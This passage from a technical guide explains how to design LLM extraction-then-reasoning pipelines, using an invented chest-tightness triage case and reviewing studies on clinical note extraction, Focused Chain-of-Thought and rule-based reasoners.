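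The objective is more useful as a way of thinking than as a calculation. Calculating it requires the joint probabilities of texts and answers, which nobody has for patients' messages, and the mutual information between a text and a record is hard to estimate. The objective also penalizes the daughter's opinion only as surplus detail, not as something that could mislead the reasoner. Her remark is short, so keeping it adds little to the first term, and the second term is defined for an ideal reader, whom the remark could not mislead.

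Both terms are averages, so they barely change when a rare but decisive detail is lost. Suppose that half of the patients who write to a clinic need care tonight, and that their messages contain only two useful details, which occur independently. The first appears in half of the messages and raises the chance of needing care tonight from 40% to 60%, which makes it worth 0.029 bits per message. The second always means that the patient needs care tonight, but it appears in only one message in 1,000, so it is worth only 0.001 bits per message. An extractor that keeps the first detail and always drops the second retains about 97% of the available information. The reasoner must then answer patients who have the second detail using only the first, and it will tell some of them to wait even though they need care tonight.

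The bottleneck objective would not necessarily drop the rare detail, because a field that is nearly always blank also adds little to the first term. The danger comes from judging an extractor by its average score. The losses are also systematic. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), which examines how software trims the text that AI agents receive, finds that the loss depends on how the cutting rule interacts with the shape of the data. An extractor that treats anecdotes as background will repeatedly lose medicines, because people often mention them in anecdotes.

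### How common the cue must be

Extraction usually trades a small loss on many cases for a larger gain on a few, so its value depends on how many cases contain a misleading cue. Suppose that a model reading the source text is right in 90% of cases without a cue and 60% of cases with one, while the pipeline is right in 86% of both. These numbers are invented. If a fraction *q* of cases contain the cue, the accuracy of direct reading is

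0.90(1 − *q*) + 0.60*q* = 0.90 − 0.30*q*

The pipeline is more accurate when direct reading's accuracy is below 0.86, which requires *q*, the share of messages containing the cue, to be greater than 0.04/0.30, or 13.3%. If 100 of 1,000 messages contain the cue, direct reading gets 870 right and the pipeline gets 860. If 200 contain it, direct reading gets 840 right and the pipeline still gets 860.

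Extraction may not remove the cue's influence completely. If the cue still costs the pipeline 5 points, the pipeline's accuracy is 0.86 − 0.05*q* and the threshold rises to 0.04/0.25, or 16%. In general, the pipeline wins when

*q* > *L* / (*D* − *R*)

where *L* is the accuracy that extraction loses on cases without a cue, *D* is the accuracy that the cue costs direct reading, and *R* is the accuracy that it still costs the pipeline. The formula assumes that *L* is positive and *D* is greater than *R*. If *D* − *R* is no larger than *L*, the pipeline cannot win even when every message contains the cue. If extraction loses nothing on ordinary cases, any reduction in the cue's effect is a gain.

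The share of patients who must argue for a wrong diagnosis before extraction is worthwhile varies greatly between models. When Zuo and colleagues' simulated patients did this, GPT-4o's score fell by 8.5 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 39. If extraction removed the patients' influence entirely but lowered scores by 4 points, it would improve GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall score once more than about 10% of patients argued this way. For GPT-4o, the share would have to exceed 47%.

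*L* is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because it is small. If a developer ran 500 cases without a cue through each system and found accuracies of 90% and 86%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points. The true loss could be anywhere from 0 to 8 points, and the threshold from 0 to 27%. Running both systems on the same cases usually narrows the range. The developer has to estimate *q* from a sample of real messages, because the share of cues in a test set is the developer's own choice. The formula also counts all errors equally, which is unreasonable when some errors could kill a patient and others only waste an appointment.

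A similar calculation has predicted results on another task. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compared the accuracy a model loses as its context grows with the accuracy it loses when one agent hands a summary to another. They measured both losses on a task that required reconciling a ledger one transaction at a time, and predicted that splitting the work among fresh agents would beat using a single agent on ledgers of more than about 10 transactions. The split system won on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested no ledger short enough for the single agent to win, so the predicted threshold is unconfirmed. The losses they measured came from length rather than misleading cues, but the accuracy of their predictions supports estimating the two losses separately.

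### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

An instruction to leave out irrelevant details combines three decisions, because "irrelevant" can mean that a detail is uninformative, that a model misuses it, or that it isn't allowed to affect the answer.

A detail is *uninformative* if it does not change the probability of any answer once the reader knows the rest of the text. For example, a clinician learns nothing about a patient's chest from the fact that the car park is full. An ideal reader loses nothing if the extractor leaves out such a detail, and a distractible model may do better without it. If a patient mentions the same allergy twice, each mention is uninformative given the other, but the extractor must still keep one of them.

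Other details are *informative but misused*. In a historical example, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models based on Llama 2 on the hospital records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder or of pouches in the colon. Normal laboratory results help distinguish these conditions. For example, normal pancreatic enzymes are evidence against pancreatitis. Yet removing all the normal results generally improved the models' diagnoses.

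The likely reason is that the models could not read the results properly. Hager and colleagues gave three of them individual results with the normal range and asked whether each was below, within or above it. The models correctly identified 26.5% to 70.2% of the low results and 24.1% to 77.2% of the high ones. They also struggled with the amount of information. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it received only the patient's history and laboratory results, without the physical examination and imaging reports. Its accuracy on gallbladder inflammation rose by 18.5 points when it received only the history and the radiologists' reports. A clinic could not use these gains directly, because it would need to know the probable diagnosis before it could choose the most helpful examination.

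Hager and colleagues add that a model should ideally perform best with all the available information. The filter compensated for a weakness of those particular models, and keeping it would deprive a model that reads laboratory results correctly of useful evidence. Developers should therefore test the filter again whenever the model changes. Restating a misused detail may also be better than deleting it. Ordinary code can compare a number with its normal range and write "lipase: normal", which preserves the evidence against pancreatitis without requiring the model to compare the numbers itself.

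The remaining details are *informative but not permitted to count*. Schurz discusses a factory that is hiring someone for a job that demands physical strength. Men are stronger on average, so an applicant's sex does help to predict performance, but using it would be unfair to a strong woman. His solution is to measure strength directly. Once the factory knows how strong an applicant is, her sex adds nothing:

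*P*(qualified | strength, sex) = *P*(qualified | strength)

Schurz calls this *screening off*. It is the same idea as sufficiency, because the permitted facts already contain whatever the forbidden fact could reveal. An extraction form for job applications should therefore omit sex and include fields for the facts that bear directly on the work, so that the omission reduces accuracy as little as possible.

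If those facts are unavailable, leaving out the forbidden detail lowers accuracy, and the organisation deliberately accepts that loss. Schurz regards this as the hardest objection to his view. He rejects the common suggestion of choosing an applicant at random, arguing that this would usually lower the expected quality of the hire and lead to more cases where a less competent applicant beats a more competent one. He recommends gathering more of the directly relevant information instead.

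A developer has to distinguish intended losses of information from accidental ones. In the mortgage case from Chun and Elkins' study, an applicant's hardship might help predict repayment, but the lender's rules exclude it. To judge the extractor, *T* should therefore be the correct decision under those rules. Removing the hardship story then loses nothing, though it would appear to lose evidence if *T* were repayment. No detail belongs permanently on a removal list, because its relevance depends on the question; age, for example, may be forbidden in hiring but is essential in triage.

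### Write the extraction form

The most reliable starting point is the list of possible answers. A triage service might choose between an ambulance, care tonight, an appointment this week and self-care. The developer should ask a clinician which facts would move a patient between each neighbouring pair. Good's theorem supports this approach, because evidence is useful only if at least one possible finding would change the best action. The clinician should also consider combinations of facts, since a lapse in taking a blood thinner and a mild ache may together change an answer that neither would change alone.

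A specialist's knowledge can matter a great deal at this stage. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison in which GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5 when an expert divided the task, while automated ways of dividing it failed. That task was not fact extraction, but the designer of an extraction form must similarly decide which information each step needs.

The clinician and developer can then leave out any remaining details that are uninformative or not permitted, and restate any that the model misuses. They can also add fields for the facts that bear directly on the decision.

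Each fact also needs its qualifiers. The word "sweating" could mean that the patient is sweating now, was sweating yesterday, isn't sweating, or has a daughter who thinks he looks sweaty. Five fields cover most of these differences:

- **Negation:** whether the fact is present, denied or not mentioned. A patient who has no chest pain differs from one who did not write about it.
- **Time:** when it began and whether it continues. A company that breached its loan terms until March is in a different position from one that is breaching them now.
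- **Speaker:** who reported it. A tenant's claim to have paid is weaker evidence than a bank's record of the payment.
- **Certainty:** how sure the speaker was. "I think I took two tablets" should not become "took two tablets".
- **Severity:** how bad or how large it is. Slight breathlessness differs from being unable to finish a sentence.

Some subjects need extra fields. A financial form needs a field for what a growth figure is compared against, and a legal form needs one for exceptions, such as "unless the landlord agrees in writing".

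No list of fields anticipates everything, so the form also needs an open field for any other fact that could change the answer. Misleading cues can re-enter through this field, so its instructions should ask for events and observations, not other people's conclusions. The extractor should still record a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. A strict word limit would control the field poorly because the extractor might drop whatever came last in the message, and *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* points out that a late field is not less important than an early one.

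The developer must also choose between extracting facts for a known question and extracting them for any question that might arise. Knowing the question lets the developer keep the record short and leave out most of the story. A record meant for any question has to keep nearly everything, since almost any detail is relevant to something, so it offers little protection from misleading cues. An organisation that expects several questions can keep the source text and run a separate extraction for each. This requires an extra model call every time, but it keeps each record short.

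### The form for the man with chest tightness

The clinic is asking how urgently the man needs care and what he should tell the people who treat him. A form with the fields above might contain these entries for this invented case.

| Fact | Status | Time | Speaker | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, aged 58 | Present | Now | Patient | Certain | Does not apply |
| Chest tightness | Present | Two hours, continuing | Patient | Certain | Not mentioned |
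| Sweating | Present | Now | Patient | Certain | Not mentioned |
| Pain in the arm, neck or jaw | Not mentioned | | | | |
| Breathlessness | Not mentioned | | | | |
| Taking a blood thinner | Ran out; pharmacy closed; new supply not mentioned | Last week | Patient | Certain | Number of missed doses not mentioned |
| Open field: "Last week was bad too" | Unclear whether he had symptoms | Last week | Patient | Unclear | Not mentioned |

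The last row contains an ambiguity that even the good four-line record left out. "Last week was bad too" may refer only to the trouble with the pharmacy, or it may also mean that his chest felt tight last week. If the form had no place for uncertainty, the extractor would have to choose one meaning or drop the sentence. With this entry, the reasoner can advise the man to mention any earlier symptoms to the ambulance crew. The two rows marked "not mentioned" prevent another error. Without them, the reasoner might treat the lack of an entry for breathlessness as evidence that he was breathing normally.

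The daughter's opinion is left out because the form is for observations, and "it's probably heartburn" is a conclusion by someone with no stated medical knowledge. Her remark that he always worries is harder to rule out. It might matter if he had written about a vague ache, but a clinician would be unlikely to give it any weight against two hours of chest tightness with sweating. If she had said that he turned grey and nearly fell, the extractor should have included that and named her as the speaker.

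## Build the extraction stage

The form for the man with chest tightness lists what the extractor should look for. The developer still has to choose the extractor's output format and model, and needs a way to catch bad records before they reach the reasoner.

### Four ways to write the record

An extractor can rewrite the source text as shorter prose, list numbered facts, copy quotations with their positions, or fill in a fixed form. The table shows how the blood thinner from the invented message appears in each format. The man mentions it in his fifth sentence: "I ran out of my blood thinner, walked down to the pharmacy and found it closed."

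| Form | Example | Tends to lose | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prose | He ran out of his blood thinner last week and could not get more because the pharmacy was closed. | Specifics, which blur into general phrases | A person reads both texts |
| Numbered facts | 4. Ran out of blood thinner last week. 5. Pharmacy was closed. | Links between facts | A person checks each line |
| Quotations with positions | "I ran out of my blood thinner" (sentence 5) | Context outside the quotation | A program finds the words; a person judges what they mean |
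| Fixed form | Blood thinner: ran out. When: last week. New supply: not stated. | Anything without a field | A program finds empty fields; a person judges the entries |

Weston and Sukhbaatar's method for removing users' opinions produces prose. Prose can describe any subject and keep the connection between the closed pharmacy and the missed medicine. But it can also be vague and still read well. For example, "he had some trouble with his medication" omits the details a doctor would want to know.

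A numbered list is easy to check and cite, but splitting a story into lines can lose the connections between events. Lines 4 and 5 in the table no longer make clear that the closed pharmacy kept the man from getting more of the medicine. Neither prose nor a list shows that anything is missing.

A program can confirm that extracted words came from the patient only if they are quotations. But a short quotation can mislead by leaving out context. A quotation from the man's fifth sentence loses the date, because "last week" is in the fourth, and "evidence of a clot" might come from "no evidence of a clot". Quotations also keep the writer's slant, and they can't show that a patient did not mention breathlessness.

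A fixed form handles that last case well because an empty breathlessness field is easy to notice. But unless the form also has an open field, it loses anything its designer did not foresee.

These formats combine well. The extractor can fill in a form and attach a quotation to each entry. The program then checks the quotations and removes them so that the patient's phrasing doesn't reach the reasoner. This requires some extra output from the extractor.

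The layout of the record seems to matter much less than its contents. Struppek and colleagues gave the model Qwen3 14B the same facts as tagged blocks, a numbered list, an unnumbered list and a run-together paragraph. It solved 98.4% to 98.8% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 with every layout, but generated 11% to 13% more tokens when the facts were not numbered.

### Focused Chain-of-Thought, step by step

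Focused Chain-of-Thought, the method that Struppek and colleagues introduced, uses numbered facts. Its first call asks the model to extract the critical information and the underlying question. The prompt tells it to write concise factual statements, include all quantities, ignore narrative detail, restate the question briefly and not solve anything. One of the paper's examples says that an apple costs $2, that a pear costs one and a half times as much, and that Eve wants to buy fruit to eat more healthily. The record should read:

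1. Price per apple: $2
2. Price per pear: 1.5 × price per apple
3. Question: total cost of 2 apples and 2 pears

The record omits Eve and her diet. The second call contains this record but not the original problem. It tells the model to use only the listed facts, reason step by step, cite each fact by number and give a final answer. The answer here is $10. The rule against solving the problem during extraction is important because the second call would present any wrong calculation in the record as a given fact.

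For the main experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote the records and four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, reasoned from them. These are the results for the largest:

| Problem set | Solved from original | Solved from record | Tokens from original | Tokens from record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (short and easy) | 97.0% | 95.7% | 1,377 | 429 |
| GSM-Hard (school problems with unusual numbers) | 70.1% | 77.0% | 4,516 | 1,785 |
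| MATH-500 (more demanding) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 4,384 | 2,309 |

The record cut token use by a factor of roughly two to three, with similar accuracy on two of the sets. Two other prompts, which asked the model to list the known conditions and then solve the problem in a single call, saved hardly any tokens.

But part of the saving came from the prompts, because the default prompt for reasoning from a record is more detailed than the one for the original problems. When Struppek and colleagues used the same short prompt for both, Qwen3 14B generated 4,246 tokens per problem from the originals and 3,184 from the records, a saving of 25%, compared with 51% under the default prompts.

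The gain on GSM-Hard comes from the model accepting implausible numbers that it would otherwise treat as errors. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three and bakes muffins with 4,933,828. When Qwen3 14B read the original, it treated the huge number as a misprint and answered $16.13. When it read the record instead, it did the arithmetic as given and answered −$9,867,630. That is correct for the test, but in a clinic the reasoner should query such a number, because a patient who writes that he took 500 tablets has probably mistyped. The gain may also come more from the instruction to use only the given facts than from the record, and Struppek and colleagues think that careful prompting could achieve the same with the original problems.

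### Where the records lost accuracy

The smaller models were less accurate when they wrote their own records. On MATH-500, the 4B model solved 98.4% of problems from GPT-5 mini's records but 93.8% from its own. Fewer than 2% of the 0.6B model's records had a valid format, and its accuracy fell from 90.2% with the original problems to 24.4% with its own records. The two largest models lost about one percentage point.

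Struppek and colleagues describe rare cases in which their extractor dropped a request for a percentage, so the reasoner answered 0.05 instead of 5%. This could happen because the extractor rewrites the question as well as the facts. A triage service can avoid the problem by having its program send the clinic's question to the reasoner word for word. If the question comes from the user, the program should copy it unless it contains a misleading cue.

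Extraction has little to improve in a text with no story to remove, and it did not raise accuracy on problems that were already condensed. On two sets of 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest, the models solved up to three fewer per set from GPT-5 mini's records than from the originals. This is weak evidence of harm because the sets are so small. The models may also have seen the original wording during training, which would give the originals an advantage over the records.

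Struppek and colleagues also gave Qwen3 14B the original problem with the record and told it to consult the original only if the record was unclear. They report a gain of 0.8 percentage points on MATH-500, but the scores they list, 98.6% and 99.2%, differ by 0.6 points, or three problems. The model generated 19% more tokens. The original probably did not supply missing facts, because the model also reached 99.2% with only the record and a shorter prompt.

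### Why five attempts say little about one answer

All of these accuracy figures are *Pass@5* scores. The model answers each problem five times, and the problem counts as solved if any of the five answers is right. If every answer has the same independent probability *p* of being right, then

Pass@5 = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>

Pass@5 is 99.0% when *p* is 0.6 and 99.999% when *p* is 0.9, so a record that cut the accuracy of single answers from 90% to 60% would lower Pass@5 by only one point. Pass@5 can therefore stay near 99% despite a serious loss of reliability. Real problems differ in difficulty, so the formula can't be used to work out the actual accuracy of the Qwen3 models, which may be much higher than 60%.

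A patient gets one answer, with nobody to pick the right one out of five, so a developer should measure the average accuracy of single answers, with and without the record, before adopting the method. The token savings are averages over all the answers, so they do not have this weakness.

### Enlarge the extractor or the reasoner?

Struppek and colleagues suggest using a large model to write the record and a smaller one to reason from it. The large model generates only a short text, 126 tokens on average for MATH-500, while the cheaper model does the long reasoning. When they varied only the size of the extractor, accuracy stopped improving at 14 billion parameters.

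*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, compared the benefits of using a larger model at each stage. A small model read a long document and a question and wrote a prose summary of the relevant parts. A second model answered from the summary. The test sets included LongHealth, which contains long medical records for 20 fictional patients, and FinanceBench, which contains questions about company filings.

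On LongHealth, replacing a Qwen-2.5 extractor of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion made the answers 1.6 times as accurate. Enlarging the reasoner from 70 to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by at most 12% on LongHealth and 1% on FinanceBench. The larger extractor used only 1.3% more computation per summary because its summaries were 4.6 times shorter. Pipelines with extractors of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored up to 4 points higher on LongHealth than GPT-4o did when it read the full records.

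The comparison partly reflects the starting points, since a 1.5B model has great difficulty with a long medical record, while a 70B model can already answer most questions from a short summary. Below that size, enlarging the reasoner helped more. It is safer to find out which stage fails more often before paying for a larger model, and not to assume that the cheapest model can handle extraction. Model family mattered even more than size, and Qwen-2.5 extractors did better than Llama ones. Using the same family for both stages brought no benefit.

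These models are old. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the Llama, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma models that wrote most of the summaries are from about the same period. A developer using a current leading model for both stages can expect smaller differences. The result is most relevant to organisations that run a small model on their own computers, as a hospital might to keep patients' messages on site.

### A score for how much of the text survives

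He and colleagues wanted to judge an extractor without running the whole pipeline, so they estimated the mutual information between source texts and summaries. They took *N* texts and had the extractor write *M* summaries of each. For every summary, they calculated how probable it was given its own text and how probable it was on average across all the texts. The estimate is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities:

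*Î*(*X*;*Z*) = (1/*NM*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [log *p*(*z*<sub>*ij*</sub>|*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − log((1/*N*) Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *p*(*z*<sub>*ij*</sub>|*x*<sub>*l*</sub>))]

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a source text and *z*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the *j*th summary of it. A summary such as "the patient is unwell" is about equally probable for any patient, so its ratio is about 1 and adds nothing to the score. A summary that could describe only one patient has a ratio of *N*. Because very small models assigned high probabilities to nonsense, He and colleagues usually calculated the probabilities with a second model of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

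Higher scores went with better results. On a collection of web pages, the correlation between the score and the reasoning model's uncertainty about the correct answer was −0.84. But the score measures how much of the text the record preserves, not how much it reveals about the correct answer, so keeping the daughter's heartburn theory would tend to raise the score.

The score also has a ceiling of log *N*, which is 4.3 bits for the 20 texts used with LongHealth. That is just enough to identify the text a summary came from. A summary can contain enough information to identify its source and still omit the fact that decides the case. Several of the larger extractors reached or nearly reached the ceiling, where the score can no longer distinguish a good extractor from a better one.

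A developer could make the score more useful by choosing texts that differ in one fact. Suppose there are only two messages, identical except that one man has run out of a blood thinner and the other has never taken one. An extractor that drops the medicine produces the same record for both and scores zero, while one that keeps it can score up to one bit. This would test whether the extractor preserves that fact, but the developer has to know in advance which fact to test.

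### What goes wrong in a summary

He and colleagues also sorted the extractors' errors into three groups, using LongHealth patients as examples:

- In 36.3% of the errors, the summary contained a wrong answer. Asked when a patient first received a diagnosis of heart disease, one extractor wrote October 1995, the date of a kidney biopsy. The correct year was 1989.
- In 33.3%, the summary contained no answer. A question about a heart procedure in May 1995 produced a summary of urinary treatment in 2020. The record listed the procedure under "Other Diagnoses", away from the main findings.
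- In 30.4%, details were missing. Asked where a patient's cancer had spread, an extractor mentioned the brain and lymph nodes but reduced the lungs, liver, heart, muscles and bone to "multiple metastases".

These are shares of the errors, so they do not show how often the extractors failed. Almost two thirds of the errors were omissions. The biopsy date shows that a wrong entry can be made up entirely of real details, joined incorrectly. A form with a separate date for each diagnosis and a list of affected organs might have prevented some of these errors, but He and colleagues tested only prose.

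### Accuracy on real clinical notes

Three more recent studies, all from 2026, tested extraction in medicine using models from 2025 or earlier. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) report the best results in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*. They asked 12 models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 100 notes from a Stanford clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, was right 97.5% of the time. Three specialist physicians averaged 96.2%, and seven of the models did not differ significantly from them.

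An accuracy of 97.5% per field leaves many records with an error. If errors were independent, only 78% of records with ten fields would be entirely correct (0.975<sup>10</sup>). Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would make that share higher. Accuracy also fell when the answer was not a simple yes or no. When choosing among seven categories of lung disease, gpt-oss-120b scored 91.1% and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 88.0%.

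The notes caused some errors. The hardest questions asked whether a patient's breathing symptoms had worsened, and accuracy on these was generally between 80% and 90%. A note might report more coughing in the history but "clinically stable" in the assessment, partly because doctors copy text forward from earlier visits. For questions about diagnosis, Chen and colleagues told the models to follow the assessment when sections disagreed. Such rules mattered a great deal, as simple questions had produced poor results in early trials. A clinic that wants the reasoner to account for a contradiction should have the extractor record both statements.

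A newer model can be a worse extractor than an older one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.0%, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 95.5%, and missed about a fifth of the correct "yes" answers. Chen and colleagues had refined their prompts on GPT-4o, which may have put other models at a disadvantage.

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. The study asked 46 models whether each of 29 conditions was present in 380 hospital notes. One of the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the conditions that the human labels listed (its *recall*), and 79% of the conditions it reported were on those labels (its *precision*). Its F1, the usual measure combining the two, was 72%, compared with 96% for the best model in the lung clinic. The conditions and notes differed between the studies, but Mukherjee and colleagues also used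 one general prompt for every condition, without the specialists' detailed rules.

Recall is especially important when choosing an extractor, because the reasoner cannot recover a fact that the extractor missed. In Mukherjee and colleagues' test, Qwen 2.5 72B had higher precision than its predecessor, Qwen 2 72B, but its recall was 58%, down from 69%. High recall alone does not make an extractor good, however. A tiny Qwen 1.5 model had a recall of 100% but a precision of 15%, because it answered "yes" to nearly everything.

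*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used a longer form, with 61 fields for each prostate cancer patient. Llama 3.1 8B filled it in from German radiotherapy notes. For ten test patients, 83.8% of the entries matched the reference, 8.6% had a different value, 2% lacked a value that the reference had, and 5.5% had a value where the reference had none. The 70B version matched on 80%, so a larger model did not help here.

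### Errors in the human reference

All of these scores depend on reference data that people produced, which can contain errors. When an expert checked the routine human entries for Nachbar and colleagues' test patients, about 7.5% needed correction. An extractor that made no errors would have scored only about 92.5% against the uncorrected entries. Among the earlier patients whose notes the team used to develop its prompts, staff had left one date field blank in 24 cases, although the notes contained the date in 23 of them. The model supplied the right date in 14 of those cases, and the original scoring counted all 14 as mismatches.

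The other two studies have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues' physicians initially disagreed on 10% to 12% of cases, then settled the reference answers among themselves, so their own score of 96.2% is probably too high. Mukherjee and colleagues had a medical student label one set of notes and a first-year radiology resident label the other, with a senior radiologist making spot checks. Without a second person labelling the same notes, nobody can tell how many of the models' apparent errors were mistakes in the labels.

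A developer should therefore have two qualified people label the test texts independently and a third settle their disagreements, before any of them sees the extractor's output. Rechecking only the entries where the extractor and the reference disagree takes less work, but it misses any errors they share and makes the extractor look better than it is.

### A valid record can still be empty

Correct formatting is a poor measure of a record's quality, although a program can check it instantly. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned logs of industrial shifts into summaries for the next crew. Every output was valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, but each had at least one required section missing or empty. The next crew could have received a summary with no events or pending tasks, even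 though the log listed several.

Microsoft's engineers checked which fields on the form had an exact counterpart in the log. More than half did, including times, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions. Ordinary code now copies those fields, and the model only makes judgements, such as which section an entry belongs in. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the program keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

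This raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. In every remaining failure, the operator had logged no system conditions, and the program had left sections blank. The engineers changed the program to record what it had examined and that it had found nothing. The share then rose to 73% and finally to 100%.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks because the engineers used only 15 synthetic logs and calculated the final score on the same logs in which they had found the faults. They also measured whether sections had content, not whether the model's judgements were right. Code that fills every gap with "nothing found" will always pass such a test, even when the model has overlooked something. Copying what can be copied is still a sound principle. A triage service could copy the patient's date of birth and the message's arrival time, though most of what matters in a free-text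 message has no field to copy from.

Struppek and colleagues also found that records with a valid format can differ in the quality of their content. Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B both wrote validly formatted records 99.8% of the time. Qwen3 14B then solved 92.8% of MATH-500 when reasoning from the 4B model's records and 97.2% when reasoning from its own. A format check would have rated the two extractors as equal, even though the 14B model's records led to 22 more solved problems.

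### Automatic checks before the reasoner runs

The program should run three checks on every record. If one fails, it can repeat the extraction once and then pass the message to a person.

1. **Check the schema.** A schema is a machine-readable description of the form. It can require every field to be present, restrict a status to a few permitted words and reject impossible values, such as an age of 580. It should also reject empty text and empty lists, which are valid JSON and caused much of the trouble in Microsoft's prototype.

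2. **Match the quotations.** The program searches the source text for the quotation attached to each entry, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation marks. Mukherjee and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the evidence that their models quoted. The extractor should quote whole sentences, so that it cannot cut off a "no", and should add a second quotation when the date is somewhere else. A match proves only that the words exist. "It's probably heartburn" would pass, so people still need to review a sample of entries against their quotations.

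3. **Require an explicit "not stated".** A blank field could mean that the patient did not mention breathlessness or that the extractor skipped the question. Only the extractor should write "not stated", and the program should treat a blank as a failure. Placeholders that resemble data are dangerous. Nachbar and colleagues' system used 1 January 1901 for unknown dates, which a schema would accept as a real date. Because an extractor could pass by writing "not stated" everywhere, the program should also search for obvious contradictions. If the medicines field says "not stated" and the message contains "blood thinner", the record should not go to the reasoner.

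## Choose the reasoning stage and its access to the source text

Once a record has passed these checks, the program sends it to the reasoner. The reasoner can be a language model, which weighs the facts and writes an answer, or a fixed rule in ordinary code, such as "if there is chest tightness with sweating, call an ambulance". It can also be a logic solver, a program that works out which conclusions follow from many rules and facts and whether any of them conflict.

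A fixed rule or a solver always gives the same answer for the same record. But neither can read prose, so the extractor has to translate the text into terms they accept, which takes judgement. Suppose a patient writes that he has "gone a bit clammy". A language model can weigh those words with everything else, but a rule about sweating needs a yes or a no. The extractor has to choose one, and its choice may determine whether an ambulance is sent.

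### A triage guideline as a fixed rule

Nurses who triage patients by telephone work through published guidelines, which list questions in order of urgency. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system that follows the same procedure, starting from the intake note that a nurse writes during the call:

1. GPT-5.2 extracts the patient's age, sex and reasons for calling.
2. A search program narrows 314 guidelines to 50, and the model picks one.
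3. The model answers every yes-or-no question in that guideline from the note.
4. Ordinary code goes through the answers from most to least urgent and takes the recommendation attached to the first "yes". Some questions lead to another guideline instead, and the model then answers that one.

On 566 synthetic cases, ALLMTS gave the correct recommendation 95% of the time, and 2% of its recommendations were too urgent. When the same model chose a recommendation without a guideline, it was correct 47% of the time, and 44% of its recommendations were too urgent. With the full text of the selected guideline, the model chose correctly 90% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the guideline rather than the rule.

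The test also favoured the system. The company that owns the guidelines wrote the cases, each to test a particular guideline question. On two outside sets of 43 and 37 short cases, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that these cases lacked the detail the guidelines require, so a nurse would have had to ask the patient for more information.

The rule did not make the whole system repeatable. Janiszewski and colleagues ran 50 cases ten times each, and the urgency level changed at least once in three cases, compared with ten cases for the model without a guideline. The code in step 4 cannot vary, so the changes came from the model's choices in the earlier steps.

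Taking the first "yes" also means that a single wrong answer can change the recommendation. Suppose 20 questions come before the correct one, and the model wrongly answers "yes" to each of them 1% of the time. If these errors are independent, 18% of patients (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>) will get a recommendation that is too urgent. These numbers are invented, and ALLMTS evidently made fewer such errors, but the example shows why a developer should measure the accuracy of the individual answers as well as that of the final recommendation.

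### The same facts, with and without a logic program

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, compared a logic program with a language model as the last step. An expert first writes a rule for the decision and an *ontology*, a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and how they can be related. A language model then reads the text and fills in assertions about it, and a logic program called Pellet applies the rule.

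One of their three tasks was to recognise hearsay, which in US evidence law is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. If a witness says that Susan told her Tom was in town, that is hearsay when the aim is to prove that Tom was in town. The other tasks were to decide whether a scientific abstract describes a method being applied to a particular problem, and whether a statement about eligibility follows from a clinical trial's criteria. Each task had 94 test cases, and eleven models took part. These are the average F1 scores:

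| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Model extracts assertions, Pellet decides | 79.8% |
| Model extracts assertions, model decides from them | 70.1% |
| Model decides from the text, after a few examples | 75.2% |
| Model reasons step by step from the text | 74.1% |

Splitting the task and leaving the decision to a language model worked worse than not splitting it. The rules were short lists of conditions that all had to hold, so the final step should have been easy. Sadowski and Chudziak conclude that the extra model call introduced new errors instead of correcting earlier ones. The same could happen in any pipeline whose reasoner is a language model, though these texts were not chosen for their misleading cues, so extraction could help less than it would with a patient's message.

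Pellet's advantage was largest for trial eligibility, at 20 points. But one condition in that rule was whether the statement follows from the criteria, which is the question itself, so the language model had in effect answered it during extraction and Pellet's output repeated that answer. For hearsay, where the hard part is working out why someone is offering a statement, Pellet's advantage was less than one point.

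The extractor's ability therefore matters more when a rule makes the decision. Averaged over the three tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained about 11 points over direct prompting with examples, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku lost about 6.

Some questions have no suitable rule. When Sadowski and Chudziak tried their method on diagnosing upper respiratory infections, it scored 14.5%, compared with 97.9% for direct prompting with examples. The same symptoms can fit several illnesses, and choosing among them depends on how common each pattern is. A clinic will struggle to write a rule for diagnosis, though it may be able to write one for deciding who needs an ambulance.

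### Two opposed extractors and a solver

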